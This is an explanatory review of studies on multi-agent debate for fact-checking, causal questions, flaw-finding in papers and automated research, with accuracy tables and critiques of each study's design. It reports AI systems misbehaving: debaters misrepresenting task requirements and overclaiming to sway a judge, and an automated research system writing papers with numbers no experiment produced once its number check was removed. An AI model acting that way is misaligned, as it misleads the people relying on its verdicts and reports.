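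On 200 puzzles of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a plain prompt, 27.5% with self-review, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% in a debate before a judge, which is 15 more puzzles than the vote. However, Liang and colleagues chose the puzzles because the obvious answer is wrong, so the challenger usually had a real error to find. In one set of 200 debates with GPT-4 in every role, the judge preferred the challenger's answer 124 times and the first debater's 67 times. On a set of mostly true claims, a judge that favored the challenger this way would mark true claims as false.

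In the study's other task, translation, debaters told to disagree on every point produced worse translations than debaters given a milder instruction. Translations also got worse when the software forced a debate to continue beyond the first round.

### DebateCV and its undecided moderator

DebateCV, He and colleagues' system in which an advocate and a challenger argue fixed stances before a moderator, is tested on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with four possible verdicts. This is a harder test than exam questions. AVeriTeC has 3,068 claims for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), a study of fact-checking with small language models, it comes with roughly 1,000 web articles per claim for systems to search.

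He and colleagues used the 500 development claims because the answers to the test claims are not public. They tried three sets of evidence: one collected by human annotators and two found by existing fact-checking systems, HerO and InFact. HerO is also the main system they compared with debate. It uses a single model, which its developers trained on the same 3,068 claims. In the results below, the moderator is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the debaters are copies of GPT-4o-mini.

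| Accuracy on 500 claims | Human-collected evidence | HerO's evidence | InFact's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Llama | 76.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| Vote of three Llama agents | 78.0% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 66.6% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| HerO, one trained Llama model | 80.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

Without training, debate made the verdicts worse by about nine or ten points. With HerO's evidence, the untrained moderator was right 53.8% of the time. *ClaimCheck* reports almost the same score, 53.2%, for GPT-4o with no evidence. The moderator chose neutral verdicts too often, with false-positive rates of 25.0% for "not enough evidence" and 6.3% for "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

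He and colleagues suspect that the model avoids contradicting either debater. The fixed stances probably make this worse, because they guarantee a case for both sides. When the claim was that Bill Gates helped to plan the Covid-19 pandemic, the advocate argued that his years of warnings about pandemics suggested foreknowledge. The moderator recognised this as speculation and chose "refuted", but a weaker moderator could easily take the existence of two arguments as a sign that the evidence is mixed.

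Accuracy was especially low in longer debates. The untrained moderator was right on 69% of the claims it settled after one round, 38% of those it settled after two and 31% of those that took three. Some decline is to be expected because harder claims take longer, but 31% is only 6 points above the 25% expected from guessing at random among four verdicts.

To train the moderator, He and colleagues ran the untrained system on all 3,068 training claims, using human-collected evidence. It got 936 wrong. For each of these, they gave GPT-4o the transcript and the correct verdict and asked it to explain how the verdict followed from the debate. They then trained the moderator on the debates it had judged correctly and on the corrected ones. Its false-positive rates fell to 0.4% and 1.1%, and its accuracy rose by 17 to 19 points.

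Most of the improvement therefore comes from training. The gap between the two trained systems is a fairer estimate of what the debate adds. It is 3.0, 2.6 and 5.8 points for the three sets of evidence, and 2.6 points is 13 claims out of 500. The debaters' extra ability explains little of this gap, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama lowered accuracy only from 72.8% to 72.6%. GPT-4o's explanations may account for more of it. When He and colleagues trained the moderator without the 936 corrected debates, it scored 63.0% with HerO's evidence, well below HerO's own 70.2%. They did not compare the moderator with a single model trained on equally good explanations but given no debate to read.

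A larger single model can also match debate. *ClaimCheck* lists HerO with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama at 75.2% on the development claims, higher than both of DebateCV's scores with searched evidence.

Individual debates do show how an exchange can help. One claim was that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. The single-model systems accepted it because parliament had rejected amendments that would have imposed such a duty, and DebateCV's advocate made the same argument. But the evidence also included a passage from the law that imposes a duty to provide care. The challenger, whose job was to look for such passages, quoted it and explained that parliament had rejected the amendments as redundant. The moderator correctly chose "refuted".

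He and colleagues also asked 36 people with postgraduate training in journalism or communications to rate the explanations for 50 claims. On a five-point scale, DebateCV averaged 3.67 for its use of evidence and HerO averaged 2.60. Both systems had given the right verdict on all 50 claims, so the ratings don't cover explanations of wrong verdicts, which could mislead readers if they are fluent.

### A courtroom that keeps searching

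Chowdhury and colleagues tested PROClaim, their courtroom system, on 120 claims from Check-COVID, a dataset for checking claims from Covid-19 news against scientific evidence. They kept only claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". The system searches a collection of medical abstracts published between 2020 and 2024.

PROClaim first breaks the claim into premises and searches for evidence on each. It also runs a search for each side, then scores every abstract for relevance and credibility and multiplies the two scores. An abstract with 0.9 for relevance and 0.5 for credibility gets 0.45, below the 0.5 needed for full admission, so the system flags it as disputed. When the sides ask for more evidence during the debate, a presiding agent refines their search queries, and the system admits only results that differ enough from the evidence it already has. The sides may also call another model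 as an expert witness. After the debate, they swap roles and argue again. Three judges, each a different model, then vote on the verdict.

One claim was that heart muscle damage is not associated with Covid-19 in hospital patients. The advocate argued that raised cardiac markers are a general sign of severe illness, and cited studies that found similar rates of heart injury in patients without Covid-19. A challenger would normally raise this kind of rival explanation, but here the advocate used it to defend a claim that two things are unrelated. The challenger cited autopsies that found dead heart muscle cells in Covid-19 patients. Two of the three judges correctly rejected the claim. By then the system had collected 124 documents and used 441,109 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

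| | Accuracy on 120 claims | Average number of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 71.7% | 5 or 12 |
| PROClaim | 81.7% | 67.5 |
| PROClaim without search during the debate | 74.2% | 37.5 |
| PROClaim without role switching | 77.5% | 54.0 |
| PROClaim with one judge | 78.3% | 68.8 |
| PROClaim without self-critique | 80.8% | 81.5 |
| One call to DeepSeek-v3.2 with retrieved evidence | 80.0% | 18.5 |
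| One call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence | 85.8% | 19.3 |

PROClaim beat standard debate, which has two debaters and one judge, by 10.0 points. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when Chowdhury and colleagues switched off the search during the debate, so they credit search with 7.5 of the 10.0 points. But the losses from removing each of the four components separately add up to 15.8 points, so 7.5 points is not a share of the 10.0. The components evidently overlap. Role switching, for instance, also brings in more documents. The version without search also had a limit of three rounds per debate instead of ten, but this probably matters little, since the full system averaged fewer than six rounds across both debates.

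Searching made the judges' verdicts more accurate, but it also made the judges disagree more. Without search, agreement among them rose from 0.468 to 0.599 (1 is perfect agreement), but judges who read the same limited evidence can easily agree on the wrong answer.

None of the tests removes the debate but keeps the documents. The closest is a single call to GPT-5-mini, which also plays PROClaim's advocate. With no debate and fewer than a third of the documents, it got 103 of 120 claims right, five more than PROClaim. That difference could be chance, but PROClaim did no better despite using about 211,000 tokens per claim, eleven times as many as standard debate.

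Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call leaves no record of competing arguments for a reviewer to inspect. They also say PROClaim could reach 95.8% if someone picked the best of three runs for each claim, but that would require already knowing the answers. The separate runs scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a spread of 16 points, which is larger than the 10-point gain.

PROClaim counts inconclusive cases as "supported", which can lead it to accept unproven claims. The test left out Check-COVID claims with too little evidence, so it could not measure how often this happens. PROClaim also scored 72.0% on 100 health claims and 78.3% on 60 general claims from two other datasets, but these tests included no rival system for comparison.

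### Debating only when the sources disagree

Saving debate for difficult claims takes less computation. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chen, Tsai and Peng, 2025) describes a system that finds ten articles on a health claim and has a model classify each as supporting or refuting it. The system discards articles that do not cover the claim's main topics. It gives each remaining article a weight from 0 to 6, with one point for each of six features of a scientific paper, such as an experimental setup, statistical significance and a discussion of limitations.

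The agreement score is the supporting weight minus the refuting weight, divided by the total. If articles with a combined weight of 15 support a claim and articles with a weight of 5 refute it, the score is (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5. The system gives a verdict without debate when the score is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, meaning at least 85% of the weight is on one side. A score of 0.5 leads to a debate of up to five rounds. The advocate presents passages from supporting articles, the challenger presents passages from refuting ones, and a judge decides between them.

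Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o and the same search engine for every system, ran each system three times, and reported the best run. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a system's verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of the right verdicts that it finds).

| F1 score | SciFact (188 claims) | TREC-Health (113 claims) | HealthFC (327 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
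| WebAgent | 80.6 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| StepByStep | 87.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Agreement score alone | 85.5 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Agreement score, then debate | 83.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |

WebAgent and StepByStep are earlier systems that search the web without a debate. The full system beat StepByStep by 0.8 points on TREC-Health and 1.4 on HealthFC, but these margins are doubtful. Chen and colleagues say all scores are averages over the supported and refuted claims, yet they report a recall of 95.1% and a precision of 69.9% for StepByStep on TREC-Health. If a system finds 95.1% of both kinds of claim in that dataset, its average precision has to be above 90%. The StepByStep scores on these two datasets probably cover only one kind of claim, so they are not comparable with the others.

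Comparing the system with and without debate is more useful, because both versions start from the same articles and no agent receives extra training. Adding debate raised the score by 3.1 points on TREC-Health and 8.1 on HealthFC, but lowered it by 2.4 on SciFact, a set of expert-written biomedical claims. Part of the gain may come from closer reading, since a model goes back to the articles before each debate and extracts the relevant passages. A single model given those passages might have resolved the conflict just as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

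The loss on SciFact may come from how the system prepares the evidence. It gives both sides the same number of articles, so if six articles support a claim and two refute it, the judge receives two for each side. This discards the ratio of supporting to refuting articles, which was the main thing the agreement score had measured.

The trigger can also miss errors that all the articles share, because it starts a debate only when they disagree. Suppose ten well-written studies all find that coffee drinkers get a lung disease more often, and none of them accounts for smoking. Every article would count as supporting the claim, the agreement score would be 1, and the system would accept the claim without a debate, even though a challenger could have caught the confounder. The system settled 50% to 65% of the claims in the three datasets without a debate, and on those it scored between 84.0 and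 92.0.

### Arguments without new evidence

In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agents had no search engine and no special training, so any gain had to come from the arguments or the judge. A model wrote one argument for a claim and one against it from memory, and neither argument responded to the other. A judge then rated each argument and picked the more persuasive one, and a formula turned the ratings into a verdict. The claims were 250 true and 250 false statements adapted from medical exam questions.

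| Model that writes the arguments | One direct call | Arguments, judged by the same model | Arguments, judged by the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 51.4% | 53.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 8B | 54.5% | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 70B | 76.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

The smallest model's score rises by 13.6 points when a much stronger model judges its arguments, but by only 2.3 points when it judges them itself. The rest of the gain comes from the stronger judge, which scored 76.0% when asked directly, without arguments. The 70B model scored seven points lower with arguments than without them. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that extra branches of argument can add noise for larger models, which already reason well step by step. They value the method mainly because people can inspect and contest each argument.

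Nearly all the models in these tests are well behind current ones. PROClaim and *ART* both suggest that debate adds less when the single model is strong, but two studies with different designs cannot establish a trend.

### When the rival is a single cheap call

DebateCV uses about 8,900 tokens to check one claim, counting what the agents read and write. A single call uses far fewer, so the extra computation could instead go to several independent answers, a larger model or more searching. If debate beats a single call, any of these might also have done so.

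He and colleagues' results allow a rough check because they include a vote of three. With GPT-4o as an untrained moderator, debate scored 2.8 points below a single GPT-4o call with human-collected evidence, 1.6 points above it with HerO's evidence and 0.4 points below it with InFact's. Compared with the vote, debate scored 3.0 points lower, 1.0 point higher and 1.0 point lower, respectively. These comparisons are still uneven, since the debaters were the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the number of calls varied with the length of the debate.

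Total scores also don't show how many answers a debate changes from right to wrong. Suppose a single model gets 350 of 500 claims right and a debate system gets 363. The debate may have corrected 13 wrong answers and introduced no errors, or corrected 60 and introduced 47 new errors. Researchers have to compare the answers claim by claim to tell these cases apart.

PROClaim's losses to a single model are easier to interpret than its wins, which could come from its extra calls, documents and judges rather than from debate. When GPT-5-mini matches or beats PROClaim with one call, the full debate system has used more computation without doing better on those claims. The arguments themselves may still have helped while something else, such as an unreliable judge, did harm. Separating these effects would require at least a comparison in which both systems read the same passages and make about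 the same number of calls.

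## Tests of flaw-finding: causal questions and errors in model answers

A debate system's total benchmark score reveals little about whether the challenger finds real flaws. Researchers can test this more directly when they know where the flaws are. Some use causal questions whose answers a program has calculated. Others use model answers with recorded errors, or research papers with planted errors.

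### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what occurs together, such as whether coffee drinkers fall ill more often. Intervention concerns what would happen if people changed something, such as how many would fall ill if everyone drank coffee. Counterfactuals concern how a past case would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a coffee drinker who fell ill would have stayed healthy without coffee.

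The counts in the coffee study answer the association question directly, with 6.4% of drinkers ill against 2.8% of non-drinkers. The intervention question requires the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over all values of z

Here Y is the outcome, X is the supposed cause, and "do" means that somebody sets X instead of observing it. The letter z stands for the value of the confounder, either "smoker" or "non-smoker". Since 40% of the people in the study smoke, the risk if everyone drank coffee is 10% × 0.4 + 1% × 0.6, or 4.6%. The risk if nobody did is also 4.6%, because each group's risk is the same without coffee.

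The formula changes only the weights. The raw figure of 6.4% uses the same two risks, weighted by the share of coffee drinkers who smoke (60%) and the share who don't. The formula's result is right only if z covers all the confounding and coffee doesn't itself affect smoking. If the study left out another confounder, the formula would still return a precise number, and nothing in the calculation would show the error.

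We can't answer the counterfactual question even with the full smoking table. It shows that 10% of smokers fall ill with or without coffee. The same smokers may fall ill either way, or coffee may harm some and protect an equal number of others. To answer the question for one person, we need further assumptions about how coffee affects the body.

### Two models debate 10,112 causal questions

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) tested debate on CLadder, a dataset of yes/no questions at all three levels. Each question describes a small network of causes in words, often with some probabilities, and a program calculates the right answer from the network. Some questions use made-up words, as in "zory affects gwet", so that a model can't rely on world knowledge.

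The debaters were Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters and trained to reason at length before answering. One, picked at random, opened by writing out the causal network, choosing a formula, filling in the numbers and giving an answer with a confidence level. The other, the challenger, looked for flaws but could agree, which ended the debate. If it disagreed, the opener could revise or defend its answer, and the challenger then gave the final reply. There was no judge, and a debate had at most four turns.

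| Accuracy | Qwen3, first answer | Qwen3, after debate | DeepSeek-R1, first answer | DeepSeek-R1, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association (3,160 questions) | 93.77% | 96.24% | 90.67% | 94.62% |
| Intervention (3,160) | 89.80% | 93.51% | 77.29% | 89.06% |
| Counterfactual (3,792) | 71.53% | 80.35% | 67.94% | 80.04% |
| All questions | 84.16% | 89.41% | 78.03% | 87.45% |

Debate helped both models at every level, and most on counterfactuals. But much of DeepSeek's gain could have been had by asking Qwen instead, since Qwen's first answers were 6 points better. On intervention questions, DeepSeek's accuracy after debate was slightly below Qwen's before it. The counterfactual results are more impressive because both models ended more than 8 points above the better model's first answers.

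When the models disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong. If each model opened about half the debates, the accuracy figures imply roughly 740 more corrections than new errors. In 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong answer that the opening model had given with more than 90% confidence.

The models, which had been prompted to be confident, were generally as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. They were also more likely to concede to a confident opponent. Vamosi and Forkert could not tell whether this was because confident critiques contained better arguments or because the models responded to the stated confidence score itself. Models often became more confident after changing an answer, and they lost no confidence after defending one.

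In about 95% of the roughly 1,170 wrong final answers, either both models had made the same mistake from the start or one had adopted the other's mistake during the debate. Only 148 debates ended in disagreement, and Vamosi and Forkert calculate that settling all of them correctly would have raised accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, or about 56 questions.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the arguments contributed. Over a fifth of DeepSeek's replies during debate were 100 characters or shorter, and some were just "yes" or "no". Qwen still improved, so being contradicted may have been enough to make it recheck its answer. The debate used two to four calls, but Vamosi and Forkert compared it only with a single first answer, not with a majority vote. They tested only one pair of models, partly because the full set of debates took 380 hours.

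### The question already names the confounder

CLadder tests whether a model can handle a confounder, which is easier than noticing that one has been left out of the description. The prompts in *CRAwDAD* describe a hypothetical world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". A challenger in the coffee debate has to think of smoking unprompted, whereas a CLadder question would list it among the causes.

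A correct answer to a causal question can leave out whether the data it needs are available. In one debate, the question was how supply affects price when demand influences both and is unobserved. The models had to say whether looking at the overall correlation was more correct than looking at it separately for each level of demand. Qwen answered no, because demand is a confounder, and wrote out the adjustment formula. DeepSeek objected that nobody can adjust for something they haven't observed, but conceded when Qwen replied that the question was about which method is correct in principle. Qwen was right about the question, but DeepSeek's objection would be decisive in a real study. An evaluator who has the coffee counts but no smoking table faces the same problem.

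CLadder also may not measure causal reasoning at all. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder software and trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the text. It scored 87%, about as well as DeepSeek after debate. A classifier can answer many intervention questions just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

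Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of the causal network, both of which are needed to derive an answer. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even with all the probabilities removed, the models stayed well above chance. On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. That is surprisingly low for models this good at mathematics, so CounterBench may have problems of its own, but the random forest scored 79.1% on it.

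Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out after CLadder's release in 2023, and Vamosi and Forkert acknowledge that the models may have seen its questions in training. Prior exposure can't easily explain why the same models did better after debating. However, the debates may have corrected arithmetic or the models' use of familiar question patterns, so the gain is weak evidence that debate would improve causal judgements about real studies.

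### Competitive, consensus and collaborative debate

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether debate can find errors in answers written by GPT-4. The answers come from the ReaLMistake dataset, which has 140 for each of three tasks: writing a mathematical word problem to given requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of the answers contain an error, such as a missed requirement, faulty reasoning or a false fact.

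Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate, including one they designed and call collaborative. In competitive debate, one debater had to argue that an answer contained an error and the other that it did not, each trying to persuade a judge. In consensus debate, the models exchanged answers and tried to agree, as in the peer debates of Du and colleagues. Collaborative debate still had two sides and a judge, but the debaters had to accept valid points from the other side, add evidence it had missed and name a possible weakness in their own case. Software checked their quotations word for word. The debate took place only when the two models' first answers differed.

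Chen and colleagues mainly report F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. With precision P and recall R, F2 is 5PR/(4P + R), so missing an error lowers the score more than raising a false alarm. From their F1 and F2 scores for each task, readers can calculate how many errors each method caught and how many sound answers it wrongly flagged.

| | Average F2 | Errors caught (of 259) | False alarms |
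|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.2 | 228 | 121 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 81.7 | 226 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74.1 | 190 | 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, competitive | 56.4 | 141 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, consensus | 85.0 | 239 | 130 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaborative | 86.3 | 245 | 138 |
| Llama and DeepSeek-R1, collaborative | 84.7 | 233 | 104 |
| Flagging every answer | about 89 | 259 | about 160 |

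Competitive debate did much worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, missing 87 more errors and raising only 58 fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, which misled the judge. The result also depended on the judge. The F2 score was 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, as in the table, and 80.2 when Llama judged the same pairing.

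The case for collaborative debate is weaker than its F2 scores make it look. The debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama caught 17 more errors than GPT-4o-mini alone, but it also raised 17 more false alarms, so it judged the same number of answers correctly. A program that flagged every answer would have a higher F2 score than any of the debates. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest F2 of the three single models in the table, yet it judged the most answers correctly.

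Pairing Llama with DeepSeek-R1 gave a more convincing result. Their collaborative debate caught seven more errors than Llama alone and raised 13 fewer false alarms. Compared with DeepSeek alone, it caught 43 more errors but also raised 53 more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile if a person checks every flagged answer, but not if the verdict is final.

### The defence of debate

Chen and colleagues conclude that debate can work if the debaters are different models and the rules reward useful information. They point out that different models often make different mistakes. If a judge could pick the right answer whenever either debater had it, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better debater alone, depending on the models and the task.

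They also compared methods at equal token use. With about 14,700 tokens per answer, collaborative debate had a higher F2 score than a vote over 14 answers from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. Over ten repeated runs, collaborative debate between these two models beat the better one by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 2.1 with Llama. Extra computation therefore can't fully explain the gains, but F2 may still favour methods that flag answers more readily.

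The benefit of debate depended on the partner. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone, but its collaborative score was 80.9 when it debated a copy of itself. It also did slightly worse than alone when its partner was the weaker Mistral-Small.

Chen and colleagues support their design with a theoretical argument. Debaters who care only about winning may settle into a babbling equilibrium, in which their messages carry no information about the right answer. A rational judge would ignore them, so competition can't guarantee any improvement. The theory ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate, but it assumes the worst equilibrium for competition and the best one for collaboration, so much of the ranking follows from the definitions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate can still be informative.

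Debate helped in *CRAwDAD*, where the challenger was free to agree, but usually hurt in the competitive debates on ReaLMistake, where one side always had to defend a wrong verdict. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results support letting the challenger concede.

### Errors planted in research papers

Scientific papers are a harder test because they are long and a flaw may be anywhere. Researchers typically insert an error into a paper and check whether an automatic review mentions it. An early test planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and models found seven, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested reviewing systems on papers altered to contain faulty research logic and found that the changes had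 no significant effect on the reviews.

By 2026, the best systems were finding about 70% of planted errors, but hardly any tests of this kind involve opposed agents. *FLAWS* (2025), one of the larger tests with 713 paper-error pairs, covers five models, each working alone. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests the system closest to a debate, 'coarse, on papers from eight fields. In 'coarse, separate agents review each section, adversarial checks test the proofs, and an editing step filters the comments. With each of the four models tried on both, 'coarse found fewer errors than a single prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, it found 20.7%, compared with 31.0% for the single prompt. The editing step may have removed valid comments, so this isn't clear evidence against the adversarial checks.

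Nguyen and colleagues had much better results with a system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary, without having agents argue against each other. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for a single prompt.

Access to evidence can also matter more than the number of agents. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested Skepthical, a system with separate agents for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors, while GPT-5.5 with equivalent instructions found 61.3%. Most of that lead came from citation errors, which Skepthical looks for by retrieving and checking the cited papers. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% and Skepthical 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

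### Missing information and false alarms

An unstated confounder is an omission, and omissions are particularly hard to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might have been left out.

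Pooling different models helped a lot, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. This suggests that a challenger that uses the same model as the advocate may miss the same omissions, although none of these systems used debate.

Tests based on real errors tend to exclude flaws that only outside information could reveal. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses papers that their authors withdrew because of critical errors, but leaves out problems that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript alone, such as unreliable raw data or errors that new observations exposed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in 26 retracted papers, but all of these errors were in equations or proofs.

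A challenger can also find many planted errors by objecting to everything. In Litvak's test, the most successful system made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models answered yes for most published articles when asked whether they contained "clear errors", and Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing unaltered copies, on which most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

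### Looking for unstated confounders

There seems to be no published test in which an advocate, a challenger and an evaluator examine studies with a known but unstated confounder. The multi-agent reviewer in *ScholarPeer* (2026) reportedly spots confounding variables and other serious flaws in experiments, but that assessment comes from a language model's summary of another model's judgements, and there was no list of known flaws to check it against.

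In *VIGOR+* (2025), a language model suggests hidden confounders, a statistical model tests whether they add information about the data, and the language model uses the results to make its next suggestions. The statistical model takes the place of an evaluator, but no model argues for or against the causal claim.

*CausalT5k* (2026) has suitable material for a debate experiment. Its cases cover confounders, selection effects and reverse causation, and in many of them the right response is to withhold a verdict and name the missing information. Some cases also have both a neutral version and one that pressures the model to change its answer, so researchers can tell whether the model is correcting a mistake or merely giving in.

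## Removing the debate step from automated research systems

Tests with planted errors show whether a challenger can find a flaw, but a research team also has to act on the objection, for example by changing an experiment or dropping a claim. Automated research systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers, and some hold debates along the way. Researchers can test the whole sequence with an ablation, in which they run such a system on the same topics with and without its debates and compare the papers.

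Comparing two different systems is much less informative than removing debate from one. On 25 machine-learning topics, AutoResearchClaw, running without human help, scored 0.442 out of 1 for analysing its results, while AI Scientist v2, a rival that relies on single agents, scored 0.261. *AutoResearchClaw* attributes part of the difference to debate. But the system also repairs its own failed code, learns from earlier runs and checks the numbers in its papers, none of which the rival does. An ablation keeps such features the same in both versions, but not the amount of computation, because the version without debate makes fewer model calls.

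### Two panels and a synthesizer

AutoResearchClaw takes a topic through 23 stages and runs two debates, each with three agents and a "synthesizer" that merges their contributions. The hypothesis debate comes before any experiment. An "innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "pragmatist" checks whether the available hardware and time are enough to test them, and a "contrarian" looks for weaknesses and confounders. The synthesizer then produces two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute and lists the comparisons each one needs.

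In the results debate, which follows the experiments, the optimist is the advocate and the skeptic is the challenger. A "methodologist" checks whether other people could reproduce the experiment and whether information from the test data has leaked into training. The synthesizer then separates supported claims from unsupported ones, and the system decides whether to start writing, adjust the experiment or go back and form new hypotheses.

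Two opposed agents seem to produce less varied hypotheses than three. With two, the debate turned into arguments for and against, and the hypotheses were 23% less diverse. Five agents used 67% more tokens than three for only 8% more diversity, because the extra agents largely repeated what the others said. These figures come from ten runs per setting, and a more diverse set of hypotheses may just contain more bad ones.

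### Paper quality with and without debate

The ablation used ten topics, such as how to scale data or handle rare categories. Each is a small machine-learning comparison that an ordinary processor can run in under ten minutes. Each version of the system attempted each topic three times without human help, and only the best-scoring paper counted. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and a paper needed at least 5 to be accepted.

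| Version | Topics completed | Mean score | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| Without debate | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Without code repair | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
| Without lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| Without number checking | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |
| Without debate or code repair | 4 | 3.47 | 0 |

Removing debate lowered the mean score by 1.37 points, more than removing any other single component. *AutoResearchClaw* reports p = 0.003 for this drop but does not name the statistical test. If debate made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about three times in 1,000. The acceptance figures are far weaker evidence. If debate had no effect and four of the twenty papers were good enough to pass, chance alone would split those four at least as unevenly as three to one more than half the time.

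The full system's mean also depends heavily on a few papers. Seven of its ten papers scored below 5, so the three accepted ones must have averaged more than 7.

Counting only the best of three runs favours versions whose results vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A version with a standard deviation of 2 points would then beat a version with a standard deviation of 1 point by 0.85 points on average, even if their mean scores were equal. Debate may well increase the variation, since the innovator's job is to propose risky hypotheses.

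Running the system several times may help about as much as debate does. In a separate experiment on the same ten topics, the full system ran once per topic without human help and averaged 4.03 over the eight valid papers it produced. This was 1.59 points below its best-of-three mean and slightly below the 4.25 that the version without debate reached with three attempts. The comparison is rough because two topics are missing from the single-run average. Still, someone with a fixed budget might do as well by running a simpler system several times and keeping the best paper, as long as the scores identify it reliably.

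The ablation removed both debates at once, so it can't show which of them helped. *AutoResearchClaw* attributes the loss to removing the pragmatist, who filters out infeasible hypotheses, and the skeptic, who questions weak findings. If most of the gain came from the pragmatist, debate mainly helped the system choose experiments it could finish, which has little to do with checking claims. Removing one role at a time would have shown how much each contributed.

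*AutoResearchClaw* also argues that the combined benefit of debate and code repair is greater than the sum of their separate benefits. The number of completed topics supports this, since removing debate alone did not reduce it, removing repair alone reduced it by four, and removing both reduced it by six. The quality scores don't support it, because the separate losses of 1.37 and 0.79 points add up to 2.16, almost the same as the combined loss of 2.15. The score comparison is also unreliable, because the four topics completed without repair or debate were probably the easier ones.

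### Invented numbers and higher acceptance

Removing the number check gives the most revealing result. While experiments run, the system records every value they produce in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. After the agent drafts the paper, a program compares each number in it with the registry. The system rejects the whole paper if an unmatched number appears in the abstract, experiments or results. Elsewhere, the program replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

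Without this check, five papers passed the grading instead of three. People who inspected the five found that three contained values that no experiment had produced. That left two accepted papers without invented results, one fewer than with the check.

This also weakens the case for debate, because the evidence that debate improved the papers comes from the same scores. A higher score may reflect a better experiment or a more careful conclusion, but it may also reflect a more convincing write-up. The inspection found no invented values in the selected papers from the version without debate, so debate was not needed to keep them out. The version that produced invented results still ran both debates, but the skeptic could not catch the inventions because the results debate ends before the writing starts.

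### Eight identical results

Topic T10 shows how a paper can pass the number check and still be useless. The system had to compare several ways of splitting small samples for cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

Running without human help, the system planned eight strategies and got the same result for all of them, with zero bias and zero variance. An automatic check flagged the identical conditions, but the run continued and the system wrote a paper. The number check passed the zeros because they were real measurements, but they could not show which strategy was best.

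This run also included the hypothesis debate. According to the appendix of *AutoResearchClaw*, the system accepted its hypotheses without checking whether the strategies would produce distinguishable results within the available computing budget. The appendix doesn't report how the skeptic responded to eight identical results in the later debate, but the system still produced the paper.

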